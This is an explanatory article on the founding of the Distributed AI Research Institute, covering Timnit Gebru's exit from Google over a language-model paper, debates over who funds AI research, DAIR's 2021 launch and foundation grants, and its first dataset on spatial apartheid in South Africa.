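# The founding of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR)

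## Why Gebru wanted an institute outside the technology companies

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a small research organisation that studies artificial intelligence and its effects on people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched it on 2 December 2021 with money from charitable foundations. "Distributed" refers to the staff, who stay in their own countries and communities. Gebru meant DAIR as an alternative to AI research carried out or funded by the largest technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These companies employ many of the field's researchers, fund others and build products on the results. Gebru launched DAIR exactly a year after her exit from Google, where she had fallen out with her managers over a research paper. Much of her case for the institute stems from that dispute.

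### From Stanford to Google's Ethical AI team

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer, worked on audio circuits at Apple and then took a doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For her thesis, she and her collaborators identified 22 million cars in Google Street View photographs of 200 US cities and used them to estimate who lived in each neighbourhood. The project impressed investors, but Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a feature for Wired, recounts that it also left her wondering whether the crime records she had matched to the cars reflected biased policing. At the field's main conference in 2016, she counted the other Black people she met and reached six, out of 8,500 attendees. Her email list for Black researchers grew into Black in AI, a non-profit organisation that held its first workshop in 2017.

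In February 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published Gender Shades, a test of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Services from IBM and Microsoft, among others, were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research and had given her bosses little warning, but the company tolerated her public criticism of its product. She faced nothing more than questions from a product manager, and the lab promoted the press coverage on its home page.

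Google hired Gebru later that year to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started the group in 2017. In TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022), she recalls that she expected to make some room at the company for people whom AI research tends to leave out, but never to transform the company itself. The team grew to about a dozen people, including sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. It mainly published research, but it also got products changed. One member spoke privately with an engineer about Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which assumed that an engineer was a "he", and Google later removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Google's cloud division adopted the team's Model Cards, short documents that record where a system works well and where it fails. The team also helped persuade Google to limit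 a face-recognition service to public figures and to media customers it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

Gebru and Mitchell had poor relations with management. They complained repeatedly about the treatment of women and Black staff, and Gebru was so blunt that one Google researcher told Simonite her conduct was "very far outside the norm".

### The language-model paper and the two accounts of her exit

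In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed to write about the risks of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google's model, BERT, already helped run its search engine, and OpenAI had just won wide attention with GPT-3. Gebru and Bender brought in colleagues, including Mitchell, and called the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title reflects the idea that such a system repeats patterns of words, like a parrot, without understanding what they mean.

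The authors ran no new experiments. They reviewed existing studies, 128 of them, and the draft described in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) sets out four risks:

- Training costs a great deal of money and energy. One earlier estimate, for an especially demanding training method, put the carbon emissions at about the lifetime output of five American cars. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
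- Developers collect text from the internet in such quantity that nobody can check it for racist or sexist language, and people with little internet access hardly figure in it.
- Companies profit from models that handle language fluently, so research effort goes there and away from systems that might understand language or manage with smaller, carefully chosen data.
- Readers easily mistake fluent text for meaningful text, which makes the models useful for deception.

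The authors had already submitted the paper to a conference when Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru in November 2020 to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and what exactly they wanted changed. Her manager was allowed only to read the criticisms aloud to her, and she wrote a six-page reply. On 1 December she offered to remove her own name if Google identified the reviewers and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after she had time to settle her team. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google's AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not meet the conditions, that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed,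 and that parts of the email to the list were inappropriate for a Google manager.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. They agree on most of the sequence of events, including that she set conditions and said she would leave if the company refused them. They disagree over whether a conditional offer to leave, at a date not yet settled, counts as a resignation when the employer ends the job immediately. On that point Gebru's description seems more natural, though she had clearly raised the possibility of leaving.

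Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full alongside Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote in her own email that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The draft did cite some of the work on efficiency and bias, although its authors thought that work insufficient, and the conference's reviewers later accepted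 the paper. Dean's objections could well have justified a revision, but they do not explain why Google demanded a retraction, and Simonite could not establish who had made that decision or why.

By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a letter of protest. Mitchell, who blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's exit, used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. Google locked her account in January and dismissed her on 19 February 2021, so the team had lost both its leaders in under three months. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that Google said she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Dean later apologised for the lack of "sensitivity"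 in the handling of Gebru's case, and Google put its responsible-AI groups under a single executive, Marian Croak.

### Who pays for AI research

Twelve days after her exit, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the field needed far more independent research, outside oversight of the companies, and more funders to choose from than corporations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. She did not conclude that companies should stop employing ethics researchers. By June 2021 she was raising money for an institute. That autumn she made the case at EmTech MIT, a technology conference, and Brown reported her remarks for MIT's business school in *Ex-Google researcher*.

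Gebru starts from the view that funders shape which questions researchers ask. The language-model paper includes a version of this argument in its complaint about misdirected effort. Alex Hanna, then at Google and later at DAIR, and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, argued more starkly in WIRED's *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) that nobody can separate corporate-funded research from power and revenue.

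Big Tech does not fund most AI research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, while the rest named no funder. The 10% covers all corporate funders, so Big Tech's share must be smaller, though the method misses any support that went unacknowledged. Universities also produce more AI research than industry does, accounting for 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

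Industry has a strong influence on AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative-AI papers from 2020 to March 2025 and found 78 citations per corporate paper and 22 per academic paper. Companies also build most of the systems that others study. Industry made 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and universities made one. However, papers from industry alone fell from 17 of the 100 most cited in 2021 to six in 2024. The index counts joint papers with universities separately, and Google still contributed to seven of the 100 in 2024.

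The companies' priorities have not displaced ethical questions either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI ethics held steady at between 5% and 7% of accepted conference papers from 2020 to 2025, while the number of such papers rose almost fourfold, to 1,213. Research on AI safety grew much faster and overtook ethics research in 2025. But not every ethics paper criticises a product, and a count of published papers leaves out studies that funders declined to pay for or companies kept to themselves. It is therefore hard to prove or refute Gebru's claim about funders with these figures.

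### Critics on the payroll and critics at universities

At EmTech, Gebru also said of researchers inside companies that "the moment you push a little hard, you're out", and that those who survive have perhaps not touched anything the company finds important. Her own exit is the obvious evidence, and other accounts from inside Google give her claim some support. After she left, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Google then announced firmer guidance that would require more input from lawyers and product teams for projects on sensitive or commercial topics.

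There is also evidence on the other side, including Gender Shades at Microsoft, the changes that the Ethical AI team won at Google, and Dean's statement that the company had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this kind of work inside companies. It found that the work had become more professional and its tools more widely used, but that training was patchy and support from the organisation uneven. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which is a reason for some caution, but also a small sign that a company will let its staff publish unflattering findings about the industry. Gebru's remark that a safe corner inside such a company is "impossible" goes too far. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the company decides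 how far its critics may go, can change its mind without warning, and need not tell outsiders what it has held back.

Gebru also objected to academia, saying that it has its own gatekeeping and harassment, does not reward long-term research, and takes money from the same companies. She cited *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare Big Tech's support for AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking. Gnewuch and Ruas quote an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. Such ties do not show that anyone distorted a result. The language-model paper offers a good argument for universities, because tenure protected Bender when she spoke freely to reporters about it. She withheld her Google co-authors' names for fear of what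 might happen to them. But most researchers do not have tenure, and academics who refuse company money must do without that funding, as Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario did when he turned down $60,000 from Google in protest.

Gebru therefore concluded that critical research needs different funding and incentives. At EmTech, she said an independent institute could take up work that no company expects to profit from and could expose fundamental flaws in technology that companies use. In *For truly ethical AI, its research must be independent from big tech*, a Guardian article published days after DAIR's launch, she asked governments to fund such institutes. Foundations and governments have their own agendas, which can also shape research questions, but they don't have commercial technology products to protect. If a field has several kinds of funder, researchers can also look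 elsewhere when one objects to their work. Gebru also wanted stronger whistleblower protections, anti-discrimination law and labour law so that people could criticise companies from inside.

### What outsiders cannot see

A serious objection to independence is that it limits access to resources. Companies hold the data, the computing power and much of the skilled staff, advantages that Brookings also lists in an analysis of industry's growing role. Eastwood reports in *Study*, a summary of research published in the journal Science in 2023, that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones and that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to private companies. In 2021 US government agencies other than the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, as much as Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the Science paper, points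 out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources. Thompson adds that industry's lead also brings cheaper and better products.

The problem has since grown worse for outsiders. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. An outsider would also have had little chance of getting Smart Reply fixed by speaking privately to the engineer in charge.

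Lacking a company's computers and private data limits some research more than others. Gender Shades tested services that were already on the market, and the language-model paper drew on published studies, so neither needed that access. Outsiders can often study how a system behaves in use or what it does to a particular group of people, but they usually cannot study how a leading model came to behave as it does. Gebru's plans were mostly feasible for outsiders. She told the EmTech audience that she wanted both criticism of systems that companies had already built and AI for specific tasks and groups of people, designed from the start around those the technology most often harms.

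## The launch on 2 December 2021: mission, funders and legal form

Gebru announced DAIR in a press release and a round of interviews, and spoke about it the same day at a summit organised by Women in AI Ethics. She was its founder and executive director, and it had one research fellow. DAIR's release, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), tied the launch date to her exit from Google a year earlier. Nothing else seems to have required that date, since the Ford Foundation had approved its grant in October. Gebru told Quartz that she had long considered an independent institute and would otherwise have built it slowly, perhaps on the side. After Google, she could not face the same fight at another company, even a small one.

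The anniversary helped bring DAIR wide press coverage, much of which opened with the dispute. Google's spokesperson declined to comment for WIRED's *Ex-Googler Timnit Gebru Starts Her Own AI Research Center* (2021), but pointed to a company report in which Google counted more than 500 of its papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. That figure counts against any suggestion that Google had abandoned the subject, but it does not answer Gebru's complaint, which was about the papers a company would rather not publish.

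### The vision statement

According to DAIR's vision statement, AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable, and it can be beneficial when the people who make and deploy it include diverse perspectives and work deliberately.

Gebru told Quartz that the biggest misconception about AI is to treat it as fate, an outside being that nobody controls, when in fact people make it and can shape it. In The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021), she also objected that companies treat profitable systems such as large language models as inevitable once they are in use, while systems that need less data, or that serve a less profitable purpose such as reviving a language, get little consideration.

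The second claim is that harms are preventable if they are considered early enough. Gebru said that large companies assess possible harms only after a system is in use, whereas DAIR wanted researchers to consider a system's purpose and risks at the start, together with the people it would affect. "Preventable" is still the boldest word in the statement, because the language-model paper had traced some problems to the size of the training text, and to prevent those a developer might have to build a much smaller system or none at all. Gebru could accept that, since in her view nobody is obliged to build the system.

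The third claim shows that DAIR did not oppose AI as such. In Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI*, Gebru again paired criticism of existing systems with "a positive model" of research that prioritizes the people AI often harms. The statement gives little detail on how this would work, and leaves open whose perspectives count and who decides when two groups want different things from the same system.

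### A counterweight to Big Tech

According to the release, DAIR would "counter Big Tech's pervasive influence" on AI research, development and deployment by giving researchers around the world a place to set their own agenda, away from organisations that reward profit over ethics and well-being. Gebru also hoped to change the companies from outside. She told The Washington Post that at Google she had achieved more by publishing papers that academics, regulators and journalists took up than by raising concerns internally.

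TIME credits Gender Shades with forcing IBM and Microsoft to update their data sets, which supports Gebru's point about publication. But she worked at Microsoft at the time, so the example is better evidence for publishing research than for leaving a large tech company.

Gebru's most sweeping remark, in the Bloomberg interview, was that all funding for AI research serves two goals, to make a large corporation as much money as possible and to "kill more people more efficiently". This describes the two richest customers for AI better than it describes who pays for the research. Taken literally, it is wrong, as the funding figures from Gnewuch and Ruas suggest. Public funders include civilian agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, which Gebru suggested to Quartz as a source of money for critical research.

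Gebru said DAIR would join an existing group of small independent institutes, including Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives. WIRED also named the AI Now Institute at New York University. DAIR's distinctive feature was its geographically distributed team, an idea Gebru took partly from Google, where her team had members in New York, Montreal, Johannesburg, Zurich and Accra. She told Quartz that they brought knowledge the team would never have had in one place. TNW's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) reports that she said at the launch-day summit that she did not want to contribute to community-rooted research that made people leave their communities for Silicon Valley. "Community-rooted" is DAIR's term for research whose questions and methods come from the people a technology affects.

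### Who paid the $3.7 million

The Washington Post reported that DAIR had received $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center, an organisation that works on diversity in technology. Bloomberg and Quartz named the same five funders. DAIR's own release listed all of them except Rockefeller. Its legal host, the charity Code for Science & Society, listed the same four in its launch-day statement, *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*.

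None of these accounts breaks down the total by funder, but the foundations' own records provide some of this information. The Ford Foundation has a public entry for its grant. *Code for Science and Society*, the MacArthur Foundation's list of its grants to the host charity, includes two for DAIR. The Rockefeller Foundation's records are the announcement *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (28 March 2022) and the tax return *2021 990 PF* (2023).

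| Funder | Amount | Period | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $1,000,000 | October 2021 to March 2024 | Core support |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1,000,000 | Two years, awarded in 2021 | Flexible support for all of DAIR's operations |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Nearly $200,000 | Paid in 2021 | The costs of developing a new AI research centre |
| Open Society Foundations | No public figure | Unknown | Unknown |
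| Kapor Center | No public figure | Unknown | Unknown |

The three known grants come to about $2.2 million. If the reported total is right and covers only these five funders, Open Society and the Kapor Center together gave about $1.5 million. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks what it calls left-of-center groups, reports in its profile *Code for Science and Society* that Open Society has given the host charity $1.25 million since 2021. That would leave about $250,000 for the Kapor Center, but the calculation is weak because Open Society could have been funding the host charity's many other projects. InfluenceWatch also reports a single MacArthur grant of $1.25 million for DAIR in 2023, while MacArthur's own list has $450,000 for that year.

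Rockefeller was almost certainly a funder in 2021, as the newspapers reported, although it announced its grant almost four months after the launch. The announcement reads like news of a fresh grant, but Rockefeller's tax return lists the grant among those it paid during 2021. The amounts listed near the host charity's name include $199,369, which fits "nearly $200,000". It is unclear why DAIR and its host left Rockefeller out of their launch statements. The foundation may have wanted to make its own announcement, since it combined the news with that of a $300,000 grant to Black in AI, which Gebru had co-founded.

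The total was large for a new institute with one research fellow, but it was only about a quarter of one per cent of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. Ford's $1 million covered two and a half years and MacArthur's $1 million covered two, so together they provided roughly $900,000 a year. DAIR could employ a small staff with that money, but it could not train anything like the industry's largest models.

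### Whom the research was for

The MacArthur Foundation described DAIR in two different ways. For the 2021 grant, it wrote that the institute would do research for marginalised communities around the world "with a focus on the needs of Black people". It said DAIR's researchers would build AI that benefited Black people and other marginalised groups, develop ways to examine existing systems for harm, and make their findings usable by advocates and community organisations.

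In its description of a second grant in 2023, the foundation repeated DAIR's vision statement and listed three areas of work: giving historically marginalised groups data they could use to argue for change, developing ways of doing research that do not exploit the people involved, and imagining different technological futures. The description does not mention Black people specifically.

Both versions of the mission were already in circulation on the day of the launch. In its statement, Code for Science and Society wrote that DAIR would foster new AI systems "by and for Black people in the US and Africa" and that members of those communities would take the lead. It also promised research for under-served communities around the world. DAIR used only the wider language in its own release, and Ford's record refers to marginalised communities and lists Africa, the United States and "worldwide"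 as the places to benefit. The 2023 text may reflect a broader programme, or only a different choice among phrases that DAIR and its partners had used from the start. The first projects fit either description, because the research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, was studying the legacy of apartheid in South African land use.

### A project inside another charity

Legally, DAIR was a project of Code for Science & Society, a charity based in Portland, Oregon. Many reports called DAIR itself a non-profit, as did the MacArthur Foundation in a notice about the launch. Under this arrangement, known as fiscal sponsorship, a foundation supports a project by paying the sponsor, which is already a registered charity. The sponsor holds the money and is legally responsible for how the project spends it. Code for Science & Society also handles finances and operations for its projects and helps them plan their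 governance and long-term funding.

Gebru did not have to set up a charity and obtain tax-exempt status before Ford could make its grant. SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) that DAIR would later become a separate non-profit.

The arrangement qualifies DAIR's claim to independence but has little bearing on its argument. The institute was independent of technology companies and universities, but it relied on Code for Science and Society for its legal existence and its bank account. The arrangement also makes DAIR's finances harder to follow. The sponsor's *Fiscal Year 2021 2022 Audited Financial Statements* (2022) record $6.9 million in grants and contributions across all its projects for the year to June 2022, nearly all of it restricted by donors to particular purposes. DAIR's $3.7 million equals more than half of that total,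 so the institute was probably among the sponsor's largest projects, although the sponsor may have booked some of the money in other years.

Two scholars agreed to advise Gebru. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* and had recently won a MacArthur fellowship and founded a non-profit to support Black women. Ciira wa Maina, a lecturer at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya, co-founded the workshop Data Science Africa and had worked on food security, climate change and conservation. Noble is known for criticizing existing technology and Maina for applying data science to practical problems in Africa, which matches the two kinds of work Gebru had in mind.

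### Plans for the first years

Gebru planned to hire five researchers over the following year. She wanted DAIR to study social media companies in places where she thought they did too little to remove dangerous content. Her main example was the violent propaganda then spreading during the war in Ethiopia, where she grew up. She told The Washington Post that she had warned Google in 2019 that it needed expertise in languages other than English to detect abusive comments. A vice-president had replied that the company had enough expertise on international audiences, although Google Translate did not offer her mother tongue.

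DAIR also planned to try out ways to pay, reward or credit the people it studied, and Gebru hoped to create a fellowship for people affected by AI. She wanted her staff to explain results to the communities concerned before moving on to the next paper. For the South African project, she and Sefala were looking for ways to let the public add to the data or correct it. According to SiliconANGLE, Gebru told Reuters that besides writing papers, DAIR would propose uses of AI against food insecurity and climate change, and teach activists and lawmakers about the technology.

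Gebru did not want her staff of half a dozen to overwork. She told Quartz that she had sometimes had to remind Sefala to enjoy her weekend, and that she would not expand the institute for the sake of growth. A team that small, working normal hours, can publish good research, but it would struggle to investigate social media, build new systems, train lawmakers and advise other organisations all at once. Gebru seems to have meant these aims as a direction for several years.

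### Gebru's worries about money

Gebru herself raised the main objection to DAIR's funding. She told Bloomberg that she did not want to depend largely on two-year grants, which could dry up if she kept provoking powerful people in technology. She also did not want funders who would try to sway her researchers. She said she did not mean the launch funders, but told The Washington Post that "Big Tech billionaires" had become important in philanthropy. In her Guardian article that month, quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR*, she wrote that antagonising a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own.

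Foundation money also constrains research, even when funders don't interfere. The formal conditions at DAIR were light. Ford and MacArthur gave money that the institute could use across its work, which is about as much freedom as a grant can offer, and nothing suggests that any launch funder interfered with a result. But the foundations had their own priorities. According to the release, they hoped that DAIR would help build the field of "public interest technology", which they had supported for years. Rockefeller wrote of "data-driven solutions" to bias and of encouraging entrepreneurship among under-represented groups. Gebru, as TIME reported, wanted to move the debate from whether systems are biased to who builds them, who benefits and who decides. A funder with Rockefeller's outlook could readily support the South African data set but be less willing to fund a study of who holds power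 in philanthropy.

Funders' main leverage is deciding whether to renew a grant. A foundation that dislikes an institute's work can let its grant end instead of censoring the work, and Gebru would have had to start thinking about replacing the first grants within about a year of the launch. Having five funders reduced this risk only somewhat, because Ford and MacArthur supplied more than half of the reported total and their grants were due to end within months of each other.

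Gebru planned to earn part of DAIR's income by advising organisations on ethical AI, which would give the institute money that no foundation could withdraw. But consulting would also bring back some of the problem she had left Google to escape, because clients have products and reputations to protect, and many of the organisations that can afford such advice sell or use AI. DAIR could decline clients more easily if other income covered its salaries, so consulting made more sense as an addition to grants than as a replacement for them.

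She suggested that the public money she had called for could come from a larger AI budget at the National Science Foundation or from a new national foundation that would support critical work from many disciplines. But she warned Quartz that governments often give research money to "the usual suspects". For the time being, DAIR would rely on foundations and grow slowly so that it would not have to compromise its values to meet payroll.

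## The first paper and the first staff, December 2021 to 2022

In the month DAIR launched, its first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, presented a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, on a dataset for studying housing segregation in South Africa. Sefala grew up in a crowded township in Limpopo province, a few miles from white families who lived in large houses. According to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024), she kept asking her father why the two places were so different.

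Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, South Africa's apartheid government forced people who were not white out of the cities and into townships, where they were given small, uniform plots on the outskirts. The country repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but the layout largely survives, and researchers call it spatial apartheid. The census hides it by putting townships and wealthy suburbs under one label, "formal residential". Internet Health Report's *AI from Above* (2022) gives the example of Tembisa, a township that shares this label with the rich suburb next to it. The government uses the census to allocate public spending, so the label makes it harder to see which areas are short of clinics and schools.

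### How the dataset works

Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) combined three existing sources in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*. The South African National Space Agency supplied 6,768 satellite images covering all nine provinces from 2006 to 2017. The national statistics agency had divided the country into 103,576 polygons, or outlined areas, and classified each by land use, such as farm, village or industrial area. The electricity company Eskom and a state research council had used satellite pictures to record the coordinates of about 12.5 million buildings. The polygons dated from 2011, so the team labelled only the 550 images from that year.

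They made the labels in four steps:

1. Ten graduate students, at least one from each province, went through all 1,655 places with the "formal residential" label and marked those they believed were townships. They often checked with relatives or residents. A place became a township if three students agreed, or if one student did and Wikipedia or another source confirmed it.
2. The researchers expanded each building's point into a circle with a radius of roughly 70 metres, enough to cover an average suburban house and its yard.
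3. They laid the circles over the polygons, so that each building took on the land use of the area around it, and merged overlapping circles of the same type.
4. They gave every pixel in the images a class. Land outside the circles became "background".

The team refined this method by repeatedly training a U-Net, a type of model that assigns a class to each pixel, and using its mistakes to find faults in the labels. Their first labels came from the polygons alone, which counted a farmer's empty fields as farm even though those fields look much like vacant land. Adding the buildings solved most of that problem. The model still confused farmhouses with smallholdings, as a person probably would, so the team merged 12 classes into four. "Wealthy" covers suburbs, smallholdings and farms. "Non-wealthy" covers townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters. The other two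 are nonresidential buildings and background.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a model because background makes up 97.6% of the pixels in the finished dataset, so a model that labelled everything as background would nearly always be right. The team therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of pixels on which the model agrees with the labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The last column below is calculated from the other two by rearranging the formula.

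| Labels used | Accuracy | κ | Accuracy expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons only, 12 classes | 61% | 0.02 | 60% |
| Polygons and buildings, 12 classes | 92.9% | 0.63 | 81% |
| Polygons and buildings, 4 classes | 96.1% | 0.76 | 84% |

These scores come from the 19 images that the team used to develop the method. In a harder test, they trained the model on eight provinces and tried it on the ninth. Accuracy was between 81% and 86%, with an average κ of 0.77, so the model works reasonably well in places it was not trained on. It was weakest on nonresidential buildings, and in Gauteng, which includes Johannesburg, it classified only 58% of them correctly.

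### What it found, and how far to trust it

To show what others could do with the data, the team applied the model to images of Gauteng from 2017 and compared the results with the 2011 labels. About 90% of vacant land had stayed vacant. Of the land developers had built on, around 60% had become wealthy housing and 30% non-wealthy housing. A separate study of the province had also found that formal housing for the better-off dominated construction.

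The paper calls these results preliminary, with good reason. The researchers had no labels for 2017, so they could not measure the model's accuracy for that year, and the images from the two years had different resolutions. They also estimated that only about 45% of wealthy pixels were still wealthy six years later. More than half of Gauteng's wealthy areas are unlikely to have changed so quickly, so much of that apparent change is probably error. The outside study makes the finding about new housing more plausible.

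The 2011 labels have weaknesses too. Students and their relatives had to remember what neighbourhoods were like years earlier, and the authors thought some townships were most likely mislabelled as suburbs. In one check of rural areas, up to 17% of the marked buildings were not there. The classes describe neighbourhoods rather than households, so a rich family in a township counts as non-wealthy, and the "wealthy" farm class presumably includes farmworkers' homes.

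MIT Technology Review reported that the team was surprised to find that more than 70% of South Africa's land was vacant. But the dataset labels any land without buildings, including fields, as "background", so the figure is a poor measure of how much land is available for housing.

Still, the labels are an achievement. The authors knew of no other public dataset that covered the whole country and separated rich neighbourhoods from poor ones. They contrasted their small budget with the $1.3 million and ten months a US conservation group had spent on a land-cover dataset for an area about a seventh the size.

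### A Google award and a Google co-author

DAIR inherited most of this project. *Raesetje Sefala CV 2021* (Sefala, 2021) dates Sefala's master's degree on the subject to February 2018 and her DAIR fellowship to August 2021, four months before the launch. Gebru was one of her advisers at the University of the Witwatersrand. Sefala's dissertation, *Using satellite images and computer vision* (Sefala, 2020), had already combined the same three sources, but its model classified only 57% of pixels correctly, with a κ of 0.43.

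Another adviser and co-author, Nyalleng Moorosi, worked at Google Research when the paper came out and later joined DAIR. Google had also given Sefala a research award and computing credits. The paper and the conference poster, *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* by Mfupe, Klein and colleagues, both acknowledge this support. The other funders were DAIR and the South African science department and state research council, which paid for a scholarship. Sefala had also won a graphics card from the chipmaker Nvidia at an African machine-learning summer school.

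DAIR's first paper therefore involved some Big Tech money, but that does not mean Google influenced it. The award went to a student, the authors disclosed it, and the subject, a map of South African townships, had nothing to do with a Google product. Because Google had nothing to lose from such a map, the paper is not evidence of how well DAIR's independence works.

The award counts against the strongest form of DAIR's argument about funding. In AlgorithmWatch's *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022), Hanna said that Google, Microsoft and Facebook fund only research that directly or indirectly serves their business models. Google's support for Sefala doesn't easily fit that claim, unless goodwill and future recruits count as serving the business. The award is consistent with Hanna's weaker claim that these companies seldom fund work against their interests.

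DAIR's independence from technology companies still allowed collaboration with their employees. Gebru later wrote a monograph, *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, with Denton, a researcher at Google.

### Hanna and Baker leave Google

The institute's next recruits also came from Google. On 2 February 2022 Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, and Dylan Baker, a software engineer, announced that they were leaving the Ethical AI team for DAIR. Hanna left that day and became DAIR's director of research the next. Baker left at the end of the month to join as an engineer and researcher. Wikipedia's entry on DAIR wrongly dates these moves to 2023. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, reprinted both resignation letters under the title *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022).

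Hanna praised the Ethical AI team as one of the most inclusive she had worked on, but said it was inclusive despite Google's culture. She was leaving because she was tired. Most of her letter, though, is a sociological argument about why companies like Google treat people of colour badly.

Hanna drew on sociologists, including Victor Ray, who see some organisations as racialized. In their view, ordinary practices of hiring, ranking and rewarding people can favour one racial group even when the written rules never mention race. She called Google a "white tech organization" in this sense, and said the same of Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. She used "white supremacy" to mean what these practices produce, whether or not managers hold racist beliefs.

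Hanna wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. She also wrote that an executive had told a staff meeting that the organisation had too few Black women to report their answers to a workplace survey without risking their anonymity. She criticised performance reviews that ignored the extra care work women did during the pandemic, and unaccountable hiring committees that resisted candidates of colour.

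In the letter, Hanna described complaint as a way to find out how such an organisation works. Hanna took the idea from the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed and applied it both to formal grievances and to conversations among colleagues. People who complain learn who can stall a case, which rules are unwritten, and which written rules managers enforce strictly against some staff and loosely for others. They can learn this even if the complaint fails, and they can find allies by listening to each other. Hanna urged technology workers to keep complaining and to develop their own analyses of their employers.

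Her best example was Google's approval process for papers. Dean had said that Gebru's paper on language models broke a two-week rule, but Google employees who examined the system found that nearly half of papers got approval within a day of the deadline. This is good evidence that managers enforced the rule selectively, but it does not show that race was the reason, because the paper also criticised a technology that Google used in its search engine. The low number of Black women could reflect Google's choices, the small number of Black women with AI doctorates, or both, and Hanna made no comparison that would separate these causes. Her concept also covers so many organisations that it cannot explain why Microsoft tolerated Gebru's criticism of its product while Google did not.

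Baker's letter was more personal, and more concerned with class and power at work. Baker had joined in 2017 through a residency programme that recruited diverse new graduates, paid them less than other junior engineers and gave them a year to prove themselves. Later, as a permanent engineer, Baker heard leaders praise diversity while the make-up of new hires stayed the same. Free food and other perks set permanent staff apart from temporary and contract workers, who made up over half of Google's workforce. Colleagues who said that "us Googlers" shaped the company were leaving those workers out.

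Baker concluded from this that listening to employees had been another perk, which Google withdrew once it became inconvenient. Leaders had no reason to let staff change the company's direction if that would slow growth. Baker put more hope in solidarity among workers and in the Alphabet Workers' Union than in better management, and remained "cautiously optimistic" about technology.

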